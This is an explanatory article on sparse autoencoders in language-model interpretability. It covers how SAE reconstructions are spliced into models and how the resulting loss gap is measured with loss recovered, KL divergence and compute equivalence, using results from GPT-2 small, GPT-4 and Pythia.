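# Replacing language model activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and the loss it costs

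## What a sparse autoencoder is and how one is spliced into a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or an apostrophe before a possessive "s". To find out what the approximation leaves out, they replace the language model's true internal state with the SAE's output, let the model finish its calculation, and measure how much worse it predicts text. This practice began for language models with two papers in autumn 2023.

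### What the language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design most current language models use, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small openly released model, and 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 6 or the values of the neurons inside an MLP.

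After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Next-token cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens of real text and measured in nats. A probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and one in twenty gives 3.0. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured 3.139 nats for GPT-2 small on their evaluation text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4 per cent for the right token. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the cross-entropy, or about 23 here.

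### Why a sum of directions

The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in toy networks. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the three directions lie 120 degrees apart and each active colour has strength 1. If only red is active, the vector's projection is 1 onto the red direction and −0.5 onto the other two,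 and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values. If red and green are both active, each gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and no information survives.

If activations have this form, we may be able to undo the packing by finding a set of directions from which every activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to the visual cortex in the 1990s. An SAE is an approximate way of doing it that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger algorithms partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself can't extract. The premise that activations have this form is still a hypothesis. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*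 notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. An SAE can only approximate those features, using several directions.

### The equations

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

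The result is a vector of $m$ non-negative numbers, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. Each of the $m$ units is a latent, and most of them are zero on any given token. The decoder adds up the directions that belong to the active latents, each in proportion to its value:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the language model may contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix for the encoder and decoder, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also write it. Bricken and colleagues learned two separate matrices. The number of latents varies even more. Braun and colleagues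 used 46,080 latents for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save the activations at one place, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

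The squared error term encourages accurate reconstruction, the penalty $S$ encourages the SAE to use few latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. In the 2023 papers, $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values. An SAE could halve this penalty without changing its output by halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

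L0, the average number of latents active per token, measures how sparse an SAE is. The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation. For a given design and number of latents, a sparser SAE generally reconstructs activations less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a kink in this trade-off, which might have marked a natural level of sparsity, but found a smooth curve.

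Three choices of $\sigma$ account for most of the SAEs in the literature:

- ReLU passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. L0 then equals $k$ by construction and the loss needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a positive threshold, which the SAE learns for each latent, and passes larger values unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on the number of active latents itself.

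### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of the latents as well as for their number, so the SAE learns to underestimate them. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through the simplest case. Take one feature in one dimension, either absent ($x = 0$) or present ($x = 1$), and let the SAE output $a$ when it is present. With a penalty of strength $c$ the loss on those tokens is

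$$(a - 1)^2 + c\,a,$$

which is smallest at $a = 1 - c/2$. With $c = 0.2$ the SAE settles on 0.9, although it could have had the correct answer. For a feature of strength $g$ in a $d$-dimensional activation, with the squared error averaged over dimensions, the learned value is $g - cd/2$. Every feature loses the same fixed amount, and one weaker than $cd/2$ vanishes altogether.

Wright and Sharkey found that their SAEs for Pythia-70M produced reconstructions that were on average 84 to 89 per cent as long as the true activations at five of the six layers, and 99.5 per cent as long at the last layer. The one-feature toy model also predicts that how often a feature occurs does not affect its shrinkage, but in their measurements it did.

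The conflict arises because the same encoder both selects which latents are active and estimates how strongly they are active. The penalty is necessary for selection, but it biases the estimates. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) makes this diagnosis and introduces an encoder that separates the two tasks. JumpReLU and TopK achieve something similar. A plain ReLU struggles because a latent's input is often slightly above zero even when its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias term removes these false activations but reduces the true ones by the same amount. A threshold removes the false activations without reducing the true ones.

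Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage directly by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Shrinkage matters for splicing because later layers receive a vector that is systematically too short, in addition to its other errors.

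### Splicing

Splicing means replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction during the model's forward pass, the calculation that turns text into predictions. Splicing at layer $l$ works as follows.

1. Run the untouched model on a text and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run the model on the same text again, but stop at layer $l$ and take the activation $x$ for each token.
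3. Encode and decode each $x$ to get $\hat{x}$.
4. Discard $x$ and put $\hat{x}$ in its place.
5. Run the remaining layers on the substituted vectors, up to the output.
6. Compare the new probabilities with the recorded ones.

The language model's weights stay frozen, so the later layers can't adapt to the reconstructions, and any change in the output comes from the reconstruction error alone. Braun and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Alex Tamkin and others, who trained the language model together with its dictionary. A model trained that way can adapt to its dictionary, so its performance is less informative about the original network.

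Researchers mostly use two quantities for the comparison in step 6. One is the loss gap, the increase in next-token cross-entropy that the splice causes. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the spliced model's next-token distribution is from the original model's and is zero only if the two agree on every token. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so a splice that only moves probability among the other tokens raises the KL divergence but leaves cross-entropy unchanged.

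The same relative error usually does less harm when $\hat{x}$ replaces only the activations inside an MLP than when it replaces the residual stream at every token. In the MLP case, the residual stream still carries the rest of the information past the SAE intact. When the residual stream itself is replaced, everything the later layers receive from the earlier ones has to pass through the SAE.

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge and on a 2021 study in which Zeyu Yun and others applied dictionary learning to a transformer. They spliced a reconstruction into the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, which raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a loss increase of 0.47 nats. They listed this result among their limitations. In October, Bricken and colleagues spliced an SAE with 4,096 latents into the 512-neuron MLP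 of a one-layer transformer. This added 21 per cent as much loss as setting the MLP's activations to zero, so by this measure the SAE recovered 79 per cent of the loss. An SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 per cent. They advised caution about such percentages because they expected a long tail of rare features, where each further gain needs more and more latents.

### Squared error as a stand-in

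Neither team used the model's predictions to train its SAE. The loss function contains only the squared error and the penalty, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with the activation. This keeps the compute needed for training low. Bricken and colleagues also saw it as an advantage because a latent's effects on the output, which play no part in training, can then serve as an independent check on whether the latent is real. When they removed single latents from the model, its predictions changed as their interpretations implied.

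But squared error counts an error of a given length the same in every direction. Suppose that the later layers respond strongly to one direction in the residual stream and ignore another. An error of length 0.1 along the ignored direction has no effect on the model's output, while an equal error along the other may change its prediction, yet both add 0.01 to the squared error. This mismatch can also distort what the SAE learns. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, split into three when they enlarged the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents. Such splits can lower the squared error whether or not the language model uses the distinction. Braun and colleagues argue that an SAE may waste much of its limited capacity in this way, on patterns in the data that matter little to the model's predictions. They add that the problem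 would disappear if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, because an SAE that minimised squared error would then find them. Cunningham and colleagues had already proposed, as a next step, training on the change in the model's output instead.

In early measurements, Gao and colleagues found that squared error and KL divergence followed a clean power law when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. Squared error was therefore a good guide to KL divergence among SAEs of one design. It was a poorer guide across designs, because TopK SAEs did less damage to the model's predictions than the alternatives at the same squared error.

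## How the loss gap is measured

Judging whether squared error is a good guide to damage requires measuring the damage itself. Researchers do this in several ways, and the same splice can score nearly perfectly on one measure and poorly on another. Let $p$ be the original model's next-token distribution at a position in a text, $q$ the spliced model's distribution at the same position, and $y$ the token that actually comes next.

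### The loss gap

Measured on the same text, the loss gap is

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{orig}} = \text{mean over positions of } \big[\ln p(y) - \ln q(y)\big].$$

The two losses should come from the same text, because cross-entropy varies a lot from one batch to the next and subtracting token by token removes most of that variation. A gap of $\Delta L$ nats multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$, so a gap of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 11 per cent, and a gap of 1 nat nearly triples it.

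Because the gap is an average of signed changes, improvements on some tokens offset harm on others. If a splice makes half the tokens 0.5 nats easier to predict and the other half 0.7 nats harder, the gap is 0.1 nats, even though the loss on every token has changed by at least 0.5. The significance of a gap also depends on the starting loss. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 nats undoes far more of what a model has learned than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0, because the loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

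### Loss recovered

Many papers convert the gap into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from a cruder intervention, usually setting the activation to zero. If $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zeroing, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0 means that it increases the loss as much as zeroing the activations does. The percentages Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 are scores of this kind. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) still uses the measure, reporting it for SAEs on four open models.

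Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Zeroing its residual stream raises the loss to 13, and splicing in an SAE instead raises it to 3. The loss recovered is 10/11, or 91 per cent, but the SAE has still increased the loss by half. Perplexity has risen from 7.4 to 20, and the typical probability of the right token has dropped from 13.5 per cent to 5 per cent. A separate, much weaker model with a loss of 3 nats would also score 91 per cent, even if its internals had nothing in common with the original's.

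Almost any reconstruction gets a high score because the denominator is so large. Zeroing the residual stream at every token removes everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer. In a transformer without bias terms, every later block then outputs zero, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss is about 11.8 nats. A model with bias terms can have an even higher loss, since the biases alone may produce a confident prediction that is nearly always wrong.

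A less destructive baseline lowers the score. One such baseline replaces each activation with the average activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose using the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. Zero and the average are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss or a lower score than this one. If the best constant gave a loss of 7 nats in the example above, the same SAE would recover 4/5 of the loss, or 80 per cent.

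Other formulas go by a similar name. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the gap by the original loss instead:

$$CE_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{orig}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

In the example, this gives 50 per cent, while the standard formula gives 91 per cent. According to the post, its scores should not be compared with scores that use zeroing as the baseline.

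Even with the standard formula, percentages from different places in a network aren't comparable. Zeroing one MLP may raise the loss by only 0.1 nats, so an SAE that adds 0.02 nats there recovers 80 per cent. If zeroing the residual stream adds 11 nats, an SAE that adds 0.5 nats there recovers 95 per cent, even though it raises the loss by 25 times as much as the MLP's SAE. The score can also fall below zero, as Mendoza-Smith found for an ordinary SAE at layer 5 of Pythia-70M, where the model predicted worse with the reconstruction than with the activation set to zero.

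Loss recovered and the loss gap rank SAEs in the same order if the SAEs are trained at the same place in the same model and tested on the same text with the same baseline. Under those conditions, loss recovered is the loss gap on a different scale. To judge how much of the model's ability survives, a reader needs the losses with the original activations, the SAE reconstructions and the baseline. If the baseline raises the loss by 11 nats, each percentage point of loss recovered equals 0.11 nats, so an increase from 97 to 99 per cent cuts the loss gap from 0.33 to 0.11 nats.

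### Compute equivalence

Compute equivalence is an attempt to put the gap on a meaningful scale. It is the training compute a new model would need to match the spliced model's loss, as a share of the compute used to train the original. Gao and colleagues reported that, with their largest SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) repeats the figure.

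The conversion relies on a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates loss to training compute $C$. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute could remove. Solving for the compute $C'$ that gives a loss of $L_{\text{orig}} + \Delta L$ yields

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{orig}} - L_\infty}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

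This measure considers the gap relative to the original model's reducible loss, which is its loss above $L_\infty$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$ and the gap is 0.1 nats. For a weak model whose loss is 3 nats above $L_\infty$, the splice is equivalent to losing 20 per cent of the training compute. For a strong model only 0.3 nats above $L_\infty$, it is equivalent to losing 85 per cent. A small gap can therefore represent a much larger setback in a frontier model than in a weaker one.

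Compute equivalence depends on a scaling curve that researchers often don't have. They need either the losses of several smaller models from the same family or a scaling law borrowed from elsewhere, and the result is sensitive to both constants. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.15 to 0.10 in the second case reduces the equivalent compute from 15 to 6 per cent of the original. Compute equivalence also has the same limitations as the loss gap, because it is calculated from it. A spliced GPT-4 that matches a smaller model's average loss may make different mistakes, and it may keep some abilities intact while losing others altogether.

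### KL divergence

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, not only the token that came next:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence weights each token's log-probability difference by the original model's probability for that token, so swapping the two distributions changes the result. If the original model's distribution $p$ is split evenly between two tokens and the spliced model's distribution $q$ gives them 0.99 and 0.01, then $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 1.61 nats, while $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.64. The first direction, which is the usual one in this literature, heavily penalises a splice that gives a very low probability to a token that was likely under the original model.

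The loss gap is different from the KL divergence between the original and spliced models, though the two are easy to confuse. Cross-entropy loss on a token is itself a KL divergence, from a distribution that puts all its weight on the actual next token to the model's prediction. The loss gap is the difference between two such divergences, one for each model, so it compares each model with the text rather than with the other model.

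To see when the two coincide, let $P$ be the distribution of the next token in real text, given the tokens before it. The expected loss gap at that position is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The logarithms are the same as in the KL divergence, but the weights come from the text instead of the model. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] - D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v \big(P(v) - p(v)\big)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

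If $P = p$, the right-hand side is zero for every splice. If $P$ and $p$ differ, it may be zero for a particular $q$, but not for every $q$. So the expected loss gap is certain to equal the KL divergence only when the text follows the model's own predictions, as it would if sampled from $p$. Unlike KL divergence, the loss gap can be negative on human text, because a splice may correct one of the model's errors.

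*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) gives a simple case in which the loss gap is zero but the KL divergence is not, because only the wrong tokens change in probability. Suppose the original model gives Paris 0.4, London 0.5 and Rome 0.1, and the spliced model gives Paris 0.4, London 0.1 and Rome 0.5. If the next word is Paris, the loss gap is zero and loss recovered is 100 per cent. But the KL divergence is 0.64 nats, and the model's top guess has changed from London to Rome.

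Whether this discrepancy survives averaging depends on the text. Imagine many passages in which the two models make these same predictions:

| How often Paris, London and Rome actually follow | Expected loss gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 (as the original model predicts) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | −0.64 | 0.64 |

In the first row, London occurs often enough for the damage to show in the average loss gap, which rises to match the KL divergence. The problem remains only where the original model's probabilities are wrong. Language models predict much ordinary text fairly well, so over a large sample the two measures should usually be closer than Gurnee's single-token case suggests. Even then, KL divergence usually needs less text for a stable estimate, because it takes every possible next token into account at each position, while the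 loss gap depends on the one that occurred.

Gurnee concludes that KL divergence is the better test of a reconstruction, because a faithful one should preserve the probability of every token. One commenter on the post wasn't sure that SAEs should be that faithful. If splicing makes the correct token much less likely, it has probably disturbed something worth explaining, but shifts among the other tokens might be little more than noise. The commenter granted that a model which is confidently wrong may also be worth explaining. Gurnee replied that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens that were unlikely under the original model, and that a good baseline would show how much of the remaining change is noise. The choice between the two measures depends on the purpose. Someone studying why a model makes a certain mistake needs the SAE to reproduce it, so a splice that corrects the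 mistake has failed, even though the correction improves the loss gap.

KL divergence, like the loss gap, isn't directly comparable across models. Many of a strong model's predictions are easy, and a small part of the model may be enough to get common words and grammatical endings right. A splice could therefore destroy a larger share of the computation in a strong model than in a weak one and still produce the same divergence.

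### Why equal squared errors can do unequal damage

Researchers who train SAEs on squared error have often had to assume that this error is connected to the model's output. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) note that they had no gold standard for judging a dictionary, and they used the training loss as a proxy they had found useful. The blog post *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis* (2026) treats the activations and the probabilities as two spaces that usually differ in which points are close together.

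Let $p_x$ be the model's output distribution as a function of the activation $x$, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. When $e$ is small, we can relate it to the KL divergence between $p_x$ and $p_{x-e}$ by expanding the divergence in powers of $e$.

1. With no error, the divergence is zero, so there is no constant term.
2. The first-order term is also zero. It contains the average gradient of $\ln p_x(v)$, weighted by $p_x(v)$, which equals the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient vanishes.
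3. The second-order term is the first that survives:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_x\,\|\,p_{x-e}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}F\,e, \qquad F = \sum_v p_x(v)\,g_v g_v^{\top}, \qquad g_v = \nabla_x \ln p_x(v).$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the activation. A small step along an eigenvector of $F$ with a large eigenvalue changes the predictions a lot, while a step along one with an eigenvalue of zero has no effect to second order. Squared error, $e^{\top}e$, is $e^{\top}Fe$ with $F$ replaced by the identity matrix, so minimising it is the same as minimising the KL divergence only if the model is equally sensitive in every direction and at every token.

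There is little reason to expect either. Gurnee raises the possibility that a model mostly doesn't use 500 of the dimensions in a 1,000-dimensional activation space. Sensitivity also changes from token to token. When the model gives nearly all the probability to one next word, even a sizeable shift in its internal scores may barely change the probabilities. Because attention passes information forward, an error at one token can also alter the predictions at later tokens. A full account therefore adds up the Fisher matrices for every prediction the activation influences.

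A two-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the log-odds of the first against the second are 3 times the activation's second coordinate. The first coordinate plays no part in the prediction. If the activation is $(10, 1)$, the log-odds are 3 and the first token has a probability of 0.953. Consider two reconstructions, each with an error of length 1:

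- $(9, 1)$ leaves the log-odds at 3. The KL divergence is zero.
- $(10, 0)$ reduces the log-odds to 0, and both tokens now have a probability of one half. The KL divergence is $0.953\ln(0.953/0.5) + 0.047\ln(0.047/0.5)$, or about 0.50 nats.

The squared error is 1 in both cases, about 1 per cent of the activation's squared length of 101.

The quadratic formula is exact for the first case but underestimates the divergence in the second. The only non-zero entry of $F$ is $3^2 \times 0.953 \times 0.047 = 0.41$, so the formula predicts 0.20 nats instead of 0.50. An error of 1 is too large for the approximation because the model becomes more sensitive as its certainty falls. For an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the formula gives 0.0020 nats and the true value is 0.0022.

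The formula also gives the same damage for overshooting and undershooting by the same amount, although the true damage differs. If the reconstruction overshoots to $(10, 2)$, the log-odds rise to 6 and the divergence is only 0.10 nats, a fifth of the divergence from undershooting by the same amount. In this toy model, at least, an SAE that systematically underestimates its latents errs in the more damaging direction.

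The same example shows why the choice of divisor for the squared error matters. If the first coordinate were 10 on every token, it would add 100 to the activation's squared length but nothing to its variance, and an SAE could reproduce it with the decoder's bias alone. If the second coordinate had a variance of 1, an error of 1 there on every token would be about 1 per cent of the squared length but give an FVU of 1, no better than always outputting the average. Some evaluation software computes FVU by dividing the total squared error by the total variation, and some computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios. For two tokens with a squared error of 1 each, at squared distances of 1 and 9 from the mean, the first method gives 20 per cent and the second gives 56 per cent.

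Using the variance doesn't solve the underlying problem, though. As *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis* points out, the directions in which activations vary most dominate the squared error. An SAE with a limited number of active latents can reduce its training loss most by reconstructing those directions well. Training barely penalizes the SAE for reconstructing a low-variance direction poorly, even if the model's predictions depend heavily on that direction.

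Some of Mendoza-Smith's results are consistent with this. His "expander" SAEs restrict each decoder direction to a few non-zero entries, which saves memory but worsens the reconstruction. On the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, an expander SAE at layer 6 had an average error 0.760 times as long as the activation and recovered 74 per cent of the loss. Another at layer 12 had almost the same relative error, 0.757, but recovered only 61 per cent. The two percentages should be comparable, because Llama models have no bias terms and zeroing the whole residual stream should therefore give the same loss at either layer. On the larger Qwen2.5-3B, an expander SAE with a relative error of 0.764 recovered 83 per cent, but the model and the baseline are also different. These comparisons confirm that relative error alone doesn't determine how much the loss rises. They can't show that the direction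 of the error is responsible, because the layers and decoder designs also differ, and errors this large are far outside the range where the Fisher approximation holds.

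## Loss measured with one layer replaced

The autumn 2023 experiments spliced SAEs into one layer of Pythia-70M and the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Researchers have since spliced them into every layer of GPT-2 small, into GPT-4 and into a range of open models. Some also reported squared error, so we can check how well it predicts the loss.

### Every layer of GPT-2 small

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released an SAE with about 25,000 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. Bloom trained the SAEs with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. Each SAE reconstructs the residual stream as it enters a layer, so the one at layer 0 reconstructs only the embeddings, the vectors that represent a token and its position before any layer has run. Without an SAE, the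 model's loss on this text is about 3.3 nats.

| Layer | Variance unexplained (%) | L0 | Loss with the SAE spliced in (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 12 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 15 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 19 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 26 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 33 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 44 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 50 | 3.44 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 57 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 65 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 54 | 3.52 |
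| 11 | 6.7 | 59 | 3.57 |

The loss gap ranges from about 0.02 nats at layer 0 to 0.27 at layer 11. Because Bloom gave the original loss to only one decimal place, each gap could be off by up to 0.05 nats, but this rounding doesn't affect the differences between layers. The gaps follow the squared error only loosely. Between layers 4 and 9, the unexplained variance nearly doubles, but the loss barely changes. Layer 3 has less than half of layer 9's unexplained variance but a higher loss. Replacing layer 11 increases the loss the most, although its SAE explains more of the variance than layer 10's does.

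Depth may be part of the reason. An error at layer 3 passes through nine layers, which can amplify or correct it, while an error at layer 11 passes through only one. But the number of active latents and the size of the activations also change from layer to layer, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good". A reader replied that 0.3 nats seemed substantial. On the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, it is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, which has seven times as many parameters. Another commenter guessed that this comparison was about right, but noted that losses for GPT-2 and Pythia aren't directly comparable because the texts and tokenisation differ. There is also no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. The post had already made a similar point by analogy with DNA sequencing, where biologists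 can't be sure that their sequencer works if they can't put a sequence back into a bacterium and have it work.

The commenters disagreed about whether the loss gap matters. One argued that an SAE doesn't need to preserve the model's loss on all text if the aim is to explain a narrow task or monitor for lies. Another replied that good reconstruction on narrow data is too easy to achieve. On a single token, the activation is one fixed vector, so a researcher could call that vector a feature and reconstruct it perfectly without learning anything about how the model handles other text. This commenter thought that an SAE that fails on the full range of text probably hasn't found the variables the model computes with. The first commenter answered that a large model may owe its abilities to a huge number of simple heuristics, and that explanations of narrow behaviours have sometimes held up on new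 prompts. A low loss gap across varied text would reassure both commenters, but the second would be more likely to count a moderate gap against the SAE.

The average gap also doesn't show how much the effect varies between cases. One commenter compared losses case by case at a single layer of GPT-2 small and found little change in most cases, with a long tail of badly affected ones. A small experiment by another commenter suggests a possible cause. An attention head that normally attended to "Mary" rather than "John" still did so when the reconstruction used only its three largest latents, but more latents were needed when "Martha" replaced "John". Fine distinctions may depend on weak latents, which an SAE is most likely to miss.

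In a companion report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom also plotted loss recovered, but warned that using a zeroed residual stream as the baseline makes the SAEs look better than they are. The same winter, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reported that SAEs on the outputs of the model's attention blocks often recovered more than 80 per cent of the loss. As with MLPs, this figure isn't comparable with a percentage for the residual stream.

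### Texts longer than the training passages

Soon after the release, Sam Marks tried to reproduce Bloom's figures at layers 1 and 7. The sparsity matched, but the losses with the reconstructions spliced in were much higher. Marks and Bloom considered bugs, padding tokens and differences in the text before Logan Riggs traced the discrepancy to passage length. Marks had tested on passages of any length, while Bloom had stopped at 128 tokens. Marks obtained Bloom's results within the first 128 tokens.

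In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders (2024) worked with Bloom to measure how the effect varies with token position. They ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in passages of 1,024 tokens, spliced in one SAE at a time, and averaged the results separately for each position. Squared error, L0 and the loss gap followed reasonable trends up to position 128, then rose steeply. The SAEs at layers 1 to 4 did worst, while one of the last layers did not degrade until about position 200. The activations' norms were only slightly smaller at late positions, so they can't explain the failure.

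At layer 0, the cause is fairly clear. GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position in a passage to the embedding of the token at that position. The research note *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024) generated every possible input to the layer 0 SAE by adding each token embedding to each position vector. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents responded to position, most of them to a range of neighbouring positions.

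After position 128, the SAE receives position vectors that were absent from its training data. It has no latents for these vectors, and they wrongly activate latents for earlier positions and unrelated tokens. For example, a latent that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to the word fragment "leep". The reconstruction error was considerably larger than a random vector of similar length would have given.

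This explanation may not extend to the later layers. Anders pointed out that the activations at layer 0 are about a tenth as large as those at any later layer, so the position vectors make up only a small part of what the later SAEs receive. The problem may also be specific to older models. Marks's SAEs for Pythia-70M didn't fail on long passages, and Pythia, like most current models, uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention calculation instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. Marks had also trained on passages of varying length, which could have helped.

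Still, the episode shows how much a loss gap can depend on the test text. Marks suggested that researchers report the gap both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths. In the comments on Anders's post, one reader was encouraged by the low loss within the training length, but saw the results beyond that length as further evidence that SAEs do poorly on text even slightly different from their training data. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to catch a model that starts to misbehave in new situations. Another reader replied that unusual behaviour doesn't have to involve unusual activations.

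### Answers on Lambada

Anders used Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must predict a specific word from a passage, to find out which abilities a splice damages. GPT-2 small answered 26.6 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly. Replacing an early layer hardly changed its accuracy, while replacing a late layer lowered it noticeably. Accuracy didn't always follow loss. The SAEs at layers 10 and 11 led to about the same loss, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with the one at layer 11.

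Anders then sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether the original model and the spliced model each answered correctly. The distributions of squared error and loss gap were roughly the same in all four groups, so neither measure, averaged over a passage, predicted which answers the splice would change. This is not very surprising, because an answer depends on the ranking of a few candidate words at one position, while the averages cover every token in the passage. In some cases the spliced model chose the correct answer although that answer's probability had fallen, because the probabilities of the competing words had fallen further.

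No questions were consistently more vulnerable than others. For the same question, a splice could make the correct answer less likely at one layer and more likely at another. The effects varied most around layers 3 and 9, and the size of the activations explained little of the variation. The average damage, however, increased with depth.

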